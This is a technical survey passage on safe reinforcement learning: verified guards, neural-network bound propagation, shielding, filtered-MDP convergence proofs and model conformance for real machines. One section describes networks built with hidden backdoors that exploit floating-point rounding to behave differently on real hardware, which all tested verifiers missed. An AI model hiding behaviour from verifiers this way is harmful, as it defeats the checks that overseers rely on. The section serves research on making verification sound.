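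Suppose the first guard for the car in front of the wall brakes at 3 m/s². Its invariant is d ≥ v²/6, so a car 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s is not allowed to coast for a second, because it would then have 10 m left and need 16.7 m to stop. Inside the invariant, the network can brake harder. If it learns to brake at 5 m/s² near the wall, a new guard that imitates it has the invariant d ≥ v²/10, which permits coasting. The agent gains freedom here from a better fallback, whereas with Feng and colleagues' adaptive shields it gains freedom from better knowledge of the car. The invariant is not guaranteed to grow in every cycle, because projection optimizes for the closest imitation of the network and not for the largest invariant.

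### What the regret bound covers

A separate theorem bounds the regret, which is how much more the guards g₁, …, g_T cost on average than the best symbolic policy g*:

average of J(g₁), …, J(g_T) − J(g*) = O( σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ )

J is the expected cost of a policy and T is the number of cycles. Four symbols measure sources of error: σ is the noise in the estimated gradients, ε is the error in projection, β is the bias from sampling, and ζ is the probability that the guard replaces the network's action. L limits how quickly the gradient of J can change. The term Lζ appears because the agent learns nothing about the network's action when the guard replaces it.

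The 1/T term is the only part of the bound that shrinks with training. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the bound's first term is 0.33 after 10 cycles and falls towards 0.10 with more cycles, while the other two terms don't change. The bound also applies to the guards, not to the combined policy that REVEL returns.

The theorem assumes that J is convex, which rules out local optima that could trap the learner, but the cost of a policy in reinforcement learning is not convex in general. Two further assumptions, taken literally, contradict each other. They make the set of policies a bounded vector space, but a vector space contains arbitrarily large multiples of its nonzero members. The proof may need only a bounded convex set of policies. The theorem is best read as showing which errors matter.

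### REVEL on ten control tasks

Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with CPO, with a version of REVEL that never updates its guard, and with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, which they penalized for violations. They wrote a worst-case model by hand for each of the ten tasks, replacing curved functions such as sines with straight upper and lower bounds. The table gives the average number of violations per training run for the unverified methods and the share of REVEL's computing time spent updating the guard.

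| Task | DDPG: violations | CPO: violations | REVEL: time spent on the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 0 | 91% |
| Noisy road | 1,130 | 8,526 | 93% |
| Obstacle | 12 | 1 | 87% |
| Pendulum | 92 | 9,906 | 8% |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 5% |
| Car racing | 4,956 | 22 | 79% |

DDPG and CPO each broke the safety rule in eight of the ten tasks. REVEL's proof rules out violations as long as the hand-written models are conformant, though each task only required safety for a bounded time. REVEL matched or beat DDPG's performance on seven tasks. It beat the fixed guard on four, two by a wide margin. In cruise control, the agent with the fixed guard slowed down first, while REVEL's agent closed the gap faster and braked later without crashing.

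The method needs a lot of computing time. On a two-dimensional version of the noisy road, updating the guard took 7.1 hours and updating the network took 16 minutes. REVEL also cannot be used on a machine that no piecewise linear policy can keep safe, because it needs a safe policy of that kind as its first guard.

### Bounding a network over a box of states

Verifiers have improved since, and some can now handle the network itself. Most networks in this work use ReLU neurons, each of which computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. A verifier starts with a box of possible network inputs and calculates bounds on each neuron, layer by layer, until it has bounds on the output. If the whole output range is safe, the network's output is safe for every input in the box. If part of the range is unsafe, the network may be dangerous or the bounds may be too loose.

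A controller with two neurons shows how bounds loosen. Let x be a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, positive to the right. The neurons compute p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, −x), and the controller shifts the car by (q − p)/2. This shift equals −x/2, so each step halves the car's distance from the centre.

Suppose x starts between −1 and 1. Both p and q lie between 0 and 1, so the shift lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two ranges puts the next x between −1.5 and 1.5. The calculation has lost the connection between position and shift, so it combines a car 1 m to the right with a further shift to the right, which the controller would never make. Each step repeats the mistake on a wider range:

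| Step | True range of x | Range from interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 m | ±1 m |
| 1 | ±0.5 m | ±1.5 m |
| 2 | ±0.25 m | ±2.25 m |
| 3 | ±0.125 m | ±3.375 m |

If the lane ends 3 m from the centre, the verifier can prove only two steps safe for a controller that is safe forever.

Splitting the box into four half-metre boxes narrows the first step's result from ±1.5 m to ±0.75 m. But the number of boxes multiplies with every dimension, and splitting each of 12 dimensions into four gives 16.8 million boxes.

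Another remedy is to bound each neuron with straight lines in x instead of fixed numbers. Between −1 and 1, p is at least x and q is at most (1 − x)/2. The next position is at most x − x/2 + (1 − x)/4 = (1 + x)/4, which never exceeds 0.5. By symmetry, the lower bound is −0.5, and both bounds are exact in this example. In larger networks, the lines fit less well, and their errors still build up. Verifying 50 steps means verifying one network made of 50 copies of the controller and the model of the car.

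### Training a policy to be verifiable

Since these bounds are formulas in the network's weights, a learning algorithm can tighten them by changing the weights. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) use this in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* to train controllers that a verifier can prove safe for a fixed number of steps, K. Their model of the environment is a ReLU network, so one tool can bound the model and the controller together.

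The training objective combines the usual reward and safety terms with a penalty for any overlap between the verifier's bounds and the failure set. An untrained controller's bounds are far too wide by step 50 for this penalty to work there, so Wu and colleagues use a curriculum that begins with a short horizon and lengthens it in stages. Training on later obstacles can make a controller lose its ability to pass earlier ones, so the algorithm stores the starting regions that came close to failure at each stage and keeps training on them.

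To save memory, the method also splits the horizon into segments and uses the bounds at the end of one segment as the starting box for the next. This reduced the time for 20 training rounds on a 20-step lane-following problem from 186 to 25 seconds. The segments span several steps because a controller trained one step at a time may be safe at step k but heading straight for an obstacle, with no way to remain safe at step k + 1.

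Even after this training, some starting states usually remain unproved. The algorithm groups them by the constraint they might violate and trains a copy of the controller for each group, repeating this until every starting state has a controller with a proof for it. At run time, the system looks up its starting state and uses the matching controller. In the hardest task, a single controller covered 74.7% of the starting regions, and several together covered all of them. The search isn't guaranteed to finish, but it did in all five tasks.

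### Horizons of 15 to 80 steps

The table compares the verified policies with the best of six other safe-learning methods in each column.

| Task | State dimensions | Steps verified | Steps verified: best other method | Reward | Reward: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Car among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
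| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Full quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

None of the other methods trained controllers for verification, so the short horizons verified for them are partly due to loose bounds. With moving obstacles, for example, one of them was safe in 99.7% of sampled runs, but the verifier could prove safety for only two steps. Making a controller easy to verify can reduce reward, as it did in lane following, but the loss was small or absent in the other tasks.

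At the quadrotors' time step of 0.02 seconds, the horizons are short, with 50 steps covering one second of flight and 15 steps covering 0.3 seconds. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that verifying a finite horizon is clearly weaker than proving an invariant set, which they consider impractical beyond the simplest systems. They also tested their policies for 500 steps from ten million sampled starting states and found no violations. By the rule of three, this puts the failure rate below about 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence, for starting states drawn the same way. The test is strong evidence of safety after step K, but it isn't a proof.

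A proof covering K steps would hold indefinitely if every run ended back in the set of starting states, because the system could then look up a controller again and the same proof would apply. Wu and colleagues don't require this, and a drone flying towards a goal would not normally return to that set. The proof applies to a real vehicle only if the neural model is conformant, which would require widening the reachable range at every step to allow for the model's error.

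### Shielding only where the proof fails

Rejecting a policy with a verifier doesn't produce a better one. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) keep the imperfect policy and use the verifier to find where it needs a shield.

Researchers trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks and kept the five best for each. In the simpler task, Particle World, none of the five collided in 100 trials, but the verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. In a later test without a shield, collision rates ranged from 0.21% to 0.62%. An agent that collides in 0.4% of runs would get through 100 trials without a collision about two times out of three, so the collision-free trials were not strong evidence of safety.

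The method first divides the input space into boxes and samples each one, splitting boxes further where safe and unsafe inputs mix. It then passes the apparently safe boxes to Marabou, a verifier that either proves a box safe or returns a counterexample. The method treats boxes with counterexamples as unsafe. In Particle World, it found about 60,000 unsafe boxes, too many to search at every decision, so a clustering step merges them into fewer, larger boxes. These can include some safe inputs, which wastes time but doesn't weaken the guarantee. At run time, the shield checks the network's action only when the input falls in an unsafe box.

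| | Particle World | Mapless navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown with a full shield | 31 to 40 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Slowdown with the guided shield | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |
| Share of decisions that used the guided shield | 29% to 45% | 1% to 62% |

Verification took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per policy in Particle World. Each query is an NP-complete problem, for which every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. For mapless navigation, the more realistic task, Corsi and colleagues skipped formal verification to save time. The figures in the right-hand column therefore have only the sampling step's probabilistic guarantee.

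The verifier checks a rule about single decisions, such as "do not turn left when there is an obstacle on the left". Obeying the rule guarantees a safe run only if it keeps the system inside an invariant safe set, and someone still has to find that set. The map of verified boxes is also valid only for one fixed network, so further training makes it obsolete.

### When rounding breaks a proof

Verifiers normally model a network using exact real arithmetic, but computers round after every operation. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of operations, which can vary between processors or even between runs on the same processor.

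In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to find counterexamples to the guarantees of MIPVerify, which certifies that no small change to an image alters a classifier's answer. They dimmed an image until the verifier only just certified it, then located the altered image that came closest to changing the answer. They added random changes of about one part in five million to that altered image until rounding error made the classifier give a wrong answer that the verifier had ruled out. A continuous network always has inputs that are only just certifiable, unless it gives every input the same answer or has no certifiable inputs. Jia and Rinard also constructed a network that was wrongly certified by CROWN, a predecessor of the verifier that Wu and colleagues use.

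More careful arithmetic inside the verifier does not solve the problem. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that valid bounds on the exact network may not hold for the network as it runs on a particular machine. They also built networks with hidden backdoors that detect the precision or order of operations and change the network's behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested missed the backdoors. A braking controller could contain a similar backdoor. If its brake signal were 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, an exact analysis would give 1 and show that the car brakes, but a single-precision onboard computer would calculate 0 and leave the brakes off.

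These attacks used image classifiers and deliberate searches, so they don't show that an honestly trained controller would fail this way. Ordinary rounding errors are tiny, and a proof with a centimetre to spare should still hold with an error of a micrometre. But the proof must include, as a disturbance, a bound on the error for the machine that runs the network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is a recent work on certifying networks as computers execute them. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic as another option, because its rounding error has a known limit. A margin sized for ordinary rounding isn't enough for a network from an untrusted supplier, because a backdoor can make the running network differ from the exact one by as much as its designer likes.

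## Whether learning still converges when a filter changes the actions

A safety filter changes what the agent learns from. If the agent proposes to accelerate and the filter brakes instead, the next state and reward result from braking. Oh and colleagues prove that an ideal filter leaves the best achievable safe return unchanged. Researchers have often assumed that filtering disrupts learning or makes the final policy worse, and Oh and colleagues cite four papers for that view, including the REVEL paper.

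### The filtered learning problem

The theorem concerns a "perfect" filter, which always executes an action that keeps the system in the viability kernel and never changes a proposed action that already does so. It may replace an unsafe proposal with any safe action, as long as the same state and proposal always lead to the same replacement.

Write φ(s, a) for the action that the filter executes when the agent proposes a in state s. The filtered MDP contains only the states in the viability kernel, but it keeps all the actions. Its transition probabilities and rewards are

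P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

The car is 20 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, and a filter replaces unsafe actions with full braking. "Accelerate" is unsafe here, so in the filtered MDP it has the same effect as full braking. Whichever of the two the agent proposes, the car covers 7.5 m in the next second and slows to 5 m/s.

The theorem assumes that every training episode starts in the viability kernel, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. It then makes three claims:

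1. The system stays in the viability kernel throughout training, whatever algorithm the agent uses.
2. Any algorithm that converges on stationary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered MDP.
3. If a policy's return in the filtered MDP is within ε of the best possible, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best safe policy in the original problem.

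The first claim is the induction argument again, since the filter executes only safe actions.

### Why convergence carries over

"Stationary" means that the transition probabilities and rewards stay the same over time. P_φ and r_φ combine a fixed environment with a fixed filter, so they are stationary too. Each filtered reward is one of the original rewards, so the filtered rewards are bounded. The filtered problem is therefore an ordinary MDP, and the convergence proof applies with P_φ and r_φ in place of P and r, without the agent needing any information about the filter.

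The filter also removes a conflict between learning and safety. Q-learning's convergence proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including unsafe ones such as driving at a wall. In the filtered MDP, the agent can safely propose these actions that often because the filter replaces them with safe ones, such as braking.

Oh and colleagues add that the algorithm's other requirements, such as suitable step sizes and enough exploration, must also hold in the filtered problem. A filter can interfere with exploration. Suppose every trip on the only road between two car parks carries a small chance of a crash. An unfiltered agent would eventually take the road, but the filter never allows it. If every episode starts in the first car park, the filtered agent learns nothing about the second, which is a problem only if the car is later started there.

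The argument also fails if the filter changes during training. RECREG needed a separate convergence proof because its shield changes as the agent learns about risk. Dynamic model predictive shielding has a similar problem. Its planner uses the agent's current value estimates to choose a substitute action, so the same rejected action can have different results early and late in training. A gatekeeper filter may still be following a plan it approved several steps earlier, so the designer would have to include the plan in the state to make the problem an MDP.

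### Why the best return stays the same

The best return from each state satisfies a Bellman equation. In the filtered MDP, the maximum runs over everything the agent can propose:

V(s) = max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ]

In the original problem, a safe policy may choose only from the safe action set:

V(s) = max over safe a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

Here E V(s′) is the average value of the next state after the executed action. The filter's first condition ensures that the executed action is always safe, and the second ensures that the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Both maxima are therefore over the same set of executed actions, so the two equations are the same. For example, if braking has value 6, coasting has value 8, and the filter replaces accelerating with braking, then accelerating also has value 6 for the filtered agent. The maximum is 8 for both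 the filtered agent, which can propose all three actions, and the safe agent, which can only brake or coast.

The right-hand side is a contraction with factor γ, so the equation has only one solution, and the best returns in the two problems are equal. Each policy's return is also the same in both, because running it through the filter produces the same executed actions. A policy within ε of the best in the filtered MDP is therefore within ε of the best safe policy.

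The choice of substitute affects how the agent learns but not the best return, even when the substitute is random. Krasowski and colleagues show that a rejected action then has the average transition probabilities and average reward of its possible replacements. The filtered problem is still a stationary MDP, and a rejected action is never worth more than its best replacement. The convergence theorem for VSRL uses much the same argument, but it compares the agent only with policies that its monitor accepts. Oh and colleagues use the viability kernel to extend the comparison to every policy that is certain to avoid failure.

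Like a shield, the filter has to stay in place after training. When full braking is the best action, accelerating has the same value in the filtered MDP, so an optimal policy may propose accelerating, which would crash the car if the filter were removed.

### What a cautious filter costs

Suppose a delivery car can take a short road that needs three steps or a long one that needs ten. It earns a reward of 1 on arrival, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The car leaves the short road at 10 m/s, 12 m from a wall. Full braking stops it in 10 m, so this is safe. A perfect filter permits the short road, and the best return is 0.9² = 0.81.

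If the filter relies on a gentle backup that brakes at 3 m/s², the backup needs 16.7 m to stop, so the filter forbids the short road. The agent must then take the long road, for a return of 0.9⁹ = 0.39. Learning converges in both cases, and the second agent's learning curve would not show that a better safe policy exists.

The same proof works for a filter that guards a smaller invariant set, but the agent finds only the best policy that stays within that set. The loss in return depends on the task. If the long road were the quicker one, the cautious filter would not reduce the return at all. A perfect filter is therefore sufficient for optimality, but a weaker one can be enough if it never blocks the actions that the best safe policy uses.

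Optimality also requires a more exact model than safety does. For safety, a conformant model is enough, even if it includes behaviour that never occurs. But if the model includes braking at only 4 m/s² and the brakes always deliver 5, the filter forbids some coasting that was safe, so it is not perfect. To build a perfect filter, engineers must know exactly which next states are possible, but they don't need to know the probabilities, which the agent can learn from experience.

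### Why the theorem says little about neural networks

The second claim applies only to algorithms that already have a convergence proof. Oh and colleagues give three examples: Q-learning with a table, actor-critic methods whose actor and critic use different step sizes, and soft policy iteration. Soft policy iteration is the idealised version of soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular deep learning algorithm for continuous actions. In practice, SAC replaces exact values with neural networks and exact policy improvements with small gradient steps, and the proof for the idealised version doesn't cover those changes. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that filtered SAC converges, because unfiltered SAC has no convergence guarantee to begin with.

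Convergence alone would not be enough for the third claim to apply either, because an actor-critic method may converge to a local optimum that is far from the best policy. The third claim does apply to a neural policy that is nearly optimal, but near-optimality would have to be established separately. The first claim requires neither convergence nor near-optimality and holds for any network.

### Two filters in Safety Gymnasium

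Oh and colleagues ran their experiments with SAC in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. The agent controls a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a fixed point inside a walled square without hitting any of four pillars. In the Circle task, the agent earns reward for driving fast along a circle and must not cross the surrounding walls.

Both filters use a fallback policy and a safety value learned with the safety Bellman update. The value-based filter overrides the agent if the learned value is too low. The rollout-based filter is a form of model predictive shielding that gives the fallback policy up to 100 steps to bring the car almost to a standstill.

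The comparison methods were CPO and unfiltered SAC. Unfiltered SAC learns about safety only because a violation ends the episode, so the agent loses its future rewards. Each method had five training runs with different random seeds. Each run lasted 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

No run with the rollout-based filter had a violation. The value-based filter allowed some because the network's safety estimates are imperfect, but there were fewer than with CPO or unfiltered SAC. CPO had the most violations in Goal, and unfiltered SAC had the most in Circle.

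In Goal, the two filtered agents had almost identical returns. CPO was well behind at 100,000 steps but caught up after training to convergence. In Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and finished with the highest return. CPO had a very low return within the allotted steps, and after further training it reached about the level of unfiltered SAC. The results probably differ between the tasks because driving fast near the walls in Circle leads to many crashes, so the filter spares the agent a lot of wasted experience, while in Goal the direct route is often safe anyway.

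The zero violations are less impressive because the rollout-based filter makes its predictions with the same simulator that runs the task. Its model is therefore exact, which no model of a physical car can be. The guarantee also has a small gap, because the filter counts the car as stopped once its speed is below 0.01. The paper treats a stopped car as safe but doesn't calculate how far it could still roll at that speed.

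The comparison also leaves out the work of preparing the filter. The fallback policy trained for two million steps, 20 times as long as the task policy in Goal, and the violation counts cover only the task policy's training. For the value-based filter, the researchers tried several safety thresholds and kept the one with the best return and fewest violations, so its results are a best case. According to the paper, all methods used models of equal capacity, but its appendix lists two layers of 256 neurons for SAC and two of 64 for CPO.

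None of this affects the theorem, but the experiments are only loosely connected to it because neither filter is perfect, SAC has no convergence proof, and nobody knows the best safe return in these tasks. The agent matched the other methods, so the filters did not hold it back compared with them.

### Replacement, projection and masking on a quadrotor

In theory, the substitute doesn't affect the best return, so any difference between the three ways to intervene must come from how the agent learns. Krasowski and colleagues measured such differences on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and must hover at a point despite small random disturbances. All the filters used the same precomputed invariant set, so only the rule for intervening varied. Each version had ten training runs of 200,000 steps.

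The table shows how the trained policies performed for four of the five algorithms. TD3 is another deep learning algorithm for continuous actions, and PPO appears twice, once with continuous actions and once with a finite list of actions. Rewards closer to zero are better. The intervention rate is the share of steps at which the filter changed the action. In the "penalty" columns, the agent lost some reward in training whenever the filter intervened, but the reported rewards exclude this penalty.

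| Algorithm and rule | Reward | Reward, penalty | Interventions | Interventions, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (continuous), projection | −0.31 | −0.33 | 47% | 44% |
| PPO (continuous), random replacement | −0.39 | −0.28 | 23% | 10% |
| PPO (continuous), failsafe replacement | −0.27 | −0.31 | 27% | 8% |
| PPO (finite), projection | −0.34 | −0.24 | 46% | 2% |
| PPO (finite), random replacement | −0.13 | −0.11 | 2% | 0% |
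| PPO (finite), failsafe replacement | −0.34 | −0.19 | 41% | 1% |
| TD3, projection | −0.25 | −0.22 | 26% | 26% |
| TD3, random replacement | −0.19 | −0.21 | 12% | 13% |
| TD3, failsafe replacement | −0.26 | −0.20 | 5% | 5% |
| SAC, projection | −0.20 | −0.19 | 52% | 49% |
| SAC, random replacement | −0.15 | −0.15 | 5% | 5% |
| SAC, failsafe replacement | −0.21 | −0.17 | 17% | 4% |

Without a filter, continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC scored between −0.86 and −0.90, with violation rates of 94% to 96%. Every filtered version did far better, but unfiltered agents that fail this often have hardly learned to fly. The benchmark therefore shows that filters help struggling agents, but gives little evidence about whether they hinder competent ones.

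Random replacement scored higher than projection with three of the four algorithms when there was no penalty. Masking's results depended even more on the algorithm. It gave TD3 its best result, −0.16, but with continuous PPO it scored −0.43, worse than any of the rules in the table. PPO's results also varied a lot, with standard deviations often around 0.1, so some of the smaller differences between them may be due to chance.

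Projection led to many more interventions than random replacement, 52% against 5% with SAC. Krasowski and colleagues noticed that projecting an action onto the edge of the safe action set often leaves very few safe actions at the next step, as when the car coasts from 20 m and then has to brake fully. They suggest projecting to a point further inside the set. Small numerical errors at the edge also sometimes left the projection problem without a solution, so projection needed its own fallback.

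### Which action the agent should record

When a filter replaces an action, the learning algorithm can record the outcome under either the proposed action or the executed one. The filtered-MDP theorem assumes it records the proposed action. Recording the executed action correctly describes what physically happened, but it can disrupt learning.

In tabular Q-learning, a blocked action would never receive an update and would keep its initial value. If that value is high, it distorts the maximum in every update that uses it, unless the algorithm excludes blocked actions. PPO has a different problem because it assumes that its recorded actions came from its current policy. With a finite set of actions and blocked actions replaced at random, PPO scored −0.13 when it recorded its own proposals and −0.42 when it recorded the executed actions, and the intervention rate rose from 2% to 82%. TD3 and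 SAC can learn from actions that another policy chose, and their scores hardly changed. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend recording executed actions only with algorithms that can learn this way.

### Action aliasing

Projection maps many different proposed actions to the same executed action. Markgraf and colleagues (2026) call this effect "action aliasing" and study it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Action Projection*.

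For the car at 20 m and 10 m/s, projection turns every proposal between 0 and 2 m/s² into coasting. Suppose coasting leads to a return of 8 and braking at 1 m/s² leads to a return of 10. A policy that proposes accelerating at 1.5 m/s² gets 8, and it would still get 8 if it proposed 1.4 or 1.6, so small changes to its proposal don't show that braking would be better.

A table-based learner doesn't have this problem, because it tries each action separately and compares the results. Many deep learning algorithms instead adjust the policy in the direction that increases its estimated return, and there is no such direction where the return is flat. Random exploration might reveal one, but if the proposals vary by only about 0.2 m/s² around 1.5 m/s², they will almost never include braking.

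Building the filter into the policy as a projection layer, as PS2-RL does, doesn't remove the difficulty, because when the filter is correcting an action, a small change in the network's output still leaves the executed action unchanged. If an action has several components, the policy can still learn from the ones the filter doesn't change. For example, if the filter limits only a car's acceleration, the policy can still learn to steer better while the filter is correcting the acceleration.

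When the filter is part of the environment, a separate network usually estimates the return of each proposal. That network learns the flat region from data and will reproduce it only roughly, so its estimate may slope slightly there. The slope could push the policy towards the safe actions or away from them.

### Penalties for interventions

A penalty can restore the missing direction for improvement. If the agent loses 0.5 for each m/s² by which the filter changes its action, a proposal of 1.5 scores 7.25 and a proposal of 1.4 scores 7.3. Training then favors lower proposals until they reach 0, and from there the agent can discover that braking scores higher still. Krasowski and colleagues used a constant penalty, which is simpler but gives less guidance, because every proposal above 0 gets the same low score and the score improves only at the edge of the safe set.

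In the table, the penalty raised the reward in eight of the 12 cases, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in one. It also reduced interventions in eight cases, most for PPO with a finite list of actions, where the intervention rate under projection fell from 46% to 2%.

In theory, a penalty doesn't reduce the best return under a perfect filter. No policy can earn more with the penalty than without it, so the best safe return remains an upper limit. The best safe policy still reaches that limit because it proposes only safe actions, which a perfect filter never changes. The penalty also makes braking earn more than proposing to accelerate, when the two would otherwise tie, so an optimal policy no longer relies on the filter to correct it.

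This argument assumes that the agent has finished learning and no longer explores at random. While it still explores, an agent close to the edge of the safe set will often trigger the penalty by accident, and it may learn to stay further from the edge than necessary. This might be why the penalty sometimes lowered the reward, and why Alshiekh and colleagues' best agent in the larger grid world was trained without a penalty. Krasowski and colleagues also warn that an agent may exploit a badly chosen penalty. They add that researchers don't yet know whether a penalty is enough or the learning rule needs a correction.

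### Machine-checked proofs of convergence

Every step in these arguments relies on older convergence proofs, which readers have checked by hand. In *CertRL*, Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020) began to verify such proofs in the theorem prover Coq. Nathan Fulton, a coauthor, also worked on Justified Speculative Control. The paper points out that methods of that kind verify the safety constraints but leave users to trust the learning algorithm, on which the agent's performance depends.

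CertRL covers value iteration and policy iteration for MDPs with finitely many states. Value iteration starts with a guess for the value of every state and repeatedly applies

V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r + γ V(s′) ]

Policy iteration alternates between calculating a policy's value and improving the policy. Both proofs use the fact that the update is a contraction and therefore has a single fixed point.

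Vajjha and colleagues avoid long calculations with limits by using a rule called metric coinduction. It applies to properties that still hold in the limit, such as "at least 5 in every state". If some starting point has such a property and each update preserves it, the fixed point has it too. By a related rule, if one update of a suitable kind does not lower a guess in any state, the fixed point is at least as high as the guess. This gives a short proof that policy iteration never makes a policy worse. If following a new policy for one step and then the old one is at least as good in every state as always following the old one, then always following the new one is too.

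Value iteration requires known transition probabilities, so it involves no trial and error. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, therefore classes CertRL as a formalisation of dynamic programming. Zhang uses the Lean 4 theorem prover to study two algorithms that learn from samples, Q-learning and linear temporal-difference learning (linear TD), and proves that both converge with probability 1 on finite MDPs when the samples come from a single run, in which each state depends on the one before. Linear TD estimates the value of a fixed policy as a weighted sum of state features.

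Zhang gives several reasons to check such proofs. One peer-reviewed paper on actor-critic methods later needed an erratum because a main result was wrong, and the first edition of a standard textbook contained a major gap. Papers also tend to skip the construction of the probability space of infinitely long runs, which a Lean proof must include in full. Zhang, who started with no knowledge of Lean, completed the work part-time in three months with help from language models.

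Everyday uses of these algorithms often don't meet the theorems' conditions. Zhang's Q-learning agent chooses its actions with a fixed policy, whereas most agents explore less as they learn. The theorem for linear TD requires that the policy can get from every state to every other. It also requires step sizes that shrink like n^−ν, with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1, which excludes the textbook choice of 1/n. A filter could make some states unreachable from others, as with the two car parks.

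A filtered MDP with finitely many states is still an MDP, so these theorems can apply to it if it meets their conditions. But neither group of theorems includes a failure set or a filter. Without a filter, they guarantee convergence to the highest return, even if the policy that achieves it crashes. To combine them with a machine-checked safety proof, someone would also have to prove that the filter and the environment together form the MDP in the convergence theorem.

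The theorems also describe calculations with exact real numbers. Zhang marks the update rule for linear TD as "noncomputable", so Lean doesn't produce a runnable program from it. The convergence results for value iteration and Q-learning concern infinitely many updates, while a real program has to stop. Value iteration commonly stops when no value changes by more than some threshold. With a threshold of 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the values can still be wrong by about 0.1. CertRL includes a separate result for a finite number of steps, but neither proof covers rounding errors or programming mistakes in the software that trains an agent.

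## Robots and vehicles: when the proof meets a real machine

A safety proof protects people only if the real machine behaves as its model predicts. For the car in front of the wall, braking strength matters most. Suppose the proof assumes the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s², but the real brakes manage only 4 m/s². A filter built on this proof lets the car keep its speed until the last moment when braking at 5 m/s² would stop it in time, and then brakes fully.

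| Speed | Stopping distance in the proof | Real stopping distance | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 12.5 m | 4.5 m/s |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 50 m | 8.9 m/s |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 112.5 m | 13.4 m/s |

The missing distance grows with the square of the speed, and the car always hits the wall at 45% of its original speed. A monitor such as ModelPlex would detect the weak brakes only once the car was braking, when it was already too late to stop. A cautious driver might never discover the error, because braking early leaves enough room to stop even with weak brakes. An agent rewarded for speed learns to drive right up to the filter's limit, so it will probably run into the error soon.

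### Testing a model against recordings

Engineers can look for such errors by comparing the model with recordings of the machine. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) defines exactly what this comparison should establish. For every permitted starting state and command sequence, the model's predicted set of outputs at each time step must contain every output the real system can produce. If it does, any safety property proved for the model also holds for the system.

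To build such a model, they start with an ordinary one that makes a single prediction and add unknown terms for disturbances, sensor noise and errors in the equations. They then look for the smallest limits on these terms that make the predicted sets contain every measurement. For the car, the ordinary model might predict braking at 4.8 m/s². If the recorded stops range from 4.6 to 5.1 m/s², the unknown term has to cover −0.2 to 0.3 m/s².

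A single recorded stop at 4.3 m/s² would refute this model, and recorded stops can never prove it because the next one may be weaker. In practice, conformance therefore means agreement with the data so far. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) requires the model to enclose all previous measurements. Tang and Althoff built such models for two robots with three degrees of freedom, and included uncertainty in the switch between free movement and contact.

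Statistics can estimate how likely future behaviour is to fall outside what was recorded. If conditions stay the same, each of n + 1 stops is equally likely to be the weakest, so the chance that the next stop is weaker than all n recorded ones is 1/(n + 1). That chance is 1% after 99 stops, and reducing it to one in a million takes about a million stops. Lützow and colleagues therefore claim a statistical guarantee for their models. A hard guarantee about the model then becomes a statistical one about the machine, unless physics or engineering sets a firm limit on the unknown terms.

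The calculation also assumes that future stops will resemble the recorded ones, but they won't if the brake pads are worn or the road is wet. Recordings of everyday driving may contain no emergency stops, and so no information about the figure the proof depends on. Because the method searches for the smallest sets that fit the measurements, some measurements usually lie at the edge of those sets. An engineer can add a margin, but a larger margin makes the filter more cautious.

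After every change to the machine, engineers must check again that the model covers its behaviour. Lützow and colleagues prove that connecting conformant models in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop produces another conformant model. For a system with five components, each available in three versions, engineers then need 15 component models instead of tests of all 243 combinations. The chances of error can add up, so if each of five models misses some behaviour in 1% of cases, the combined model may do so in up to 5%. Lützow and colleagues tried the approach on a test bench for car brakes, where they modelled a hydraulic unit from its inputs and outputs alone.

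### A robot arm that can always stop in time

The same research group at the Technical University of Munich has taken one safety filter from simulation to a real robot. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, designed it for a six-joint arm mounted on a table where a person is working. The learning agent chooses new target joint angles five times a second, and the filter checks the arm's motion 250 times a second.

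The filter needs the positions of the person's joints to within a known error, for example from a motion-capture system. It calculates the space that each part of the body could reach before the robot arm has stopped, assuming that none of the person's joints moves faster than 2 m/s, a limit from an industrial safety standard. It encloses this space in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends, because a computer can quickly test whether two capsules overlap. Other capsules enclose the space that each part of the robot arm will move through.

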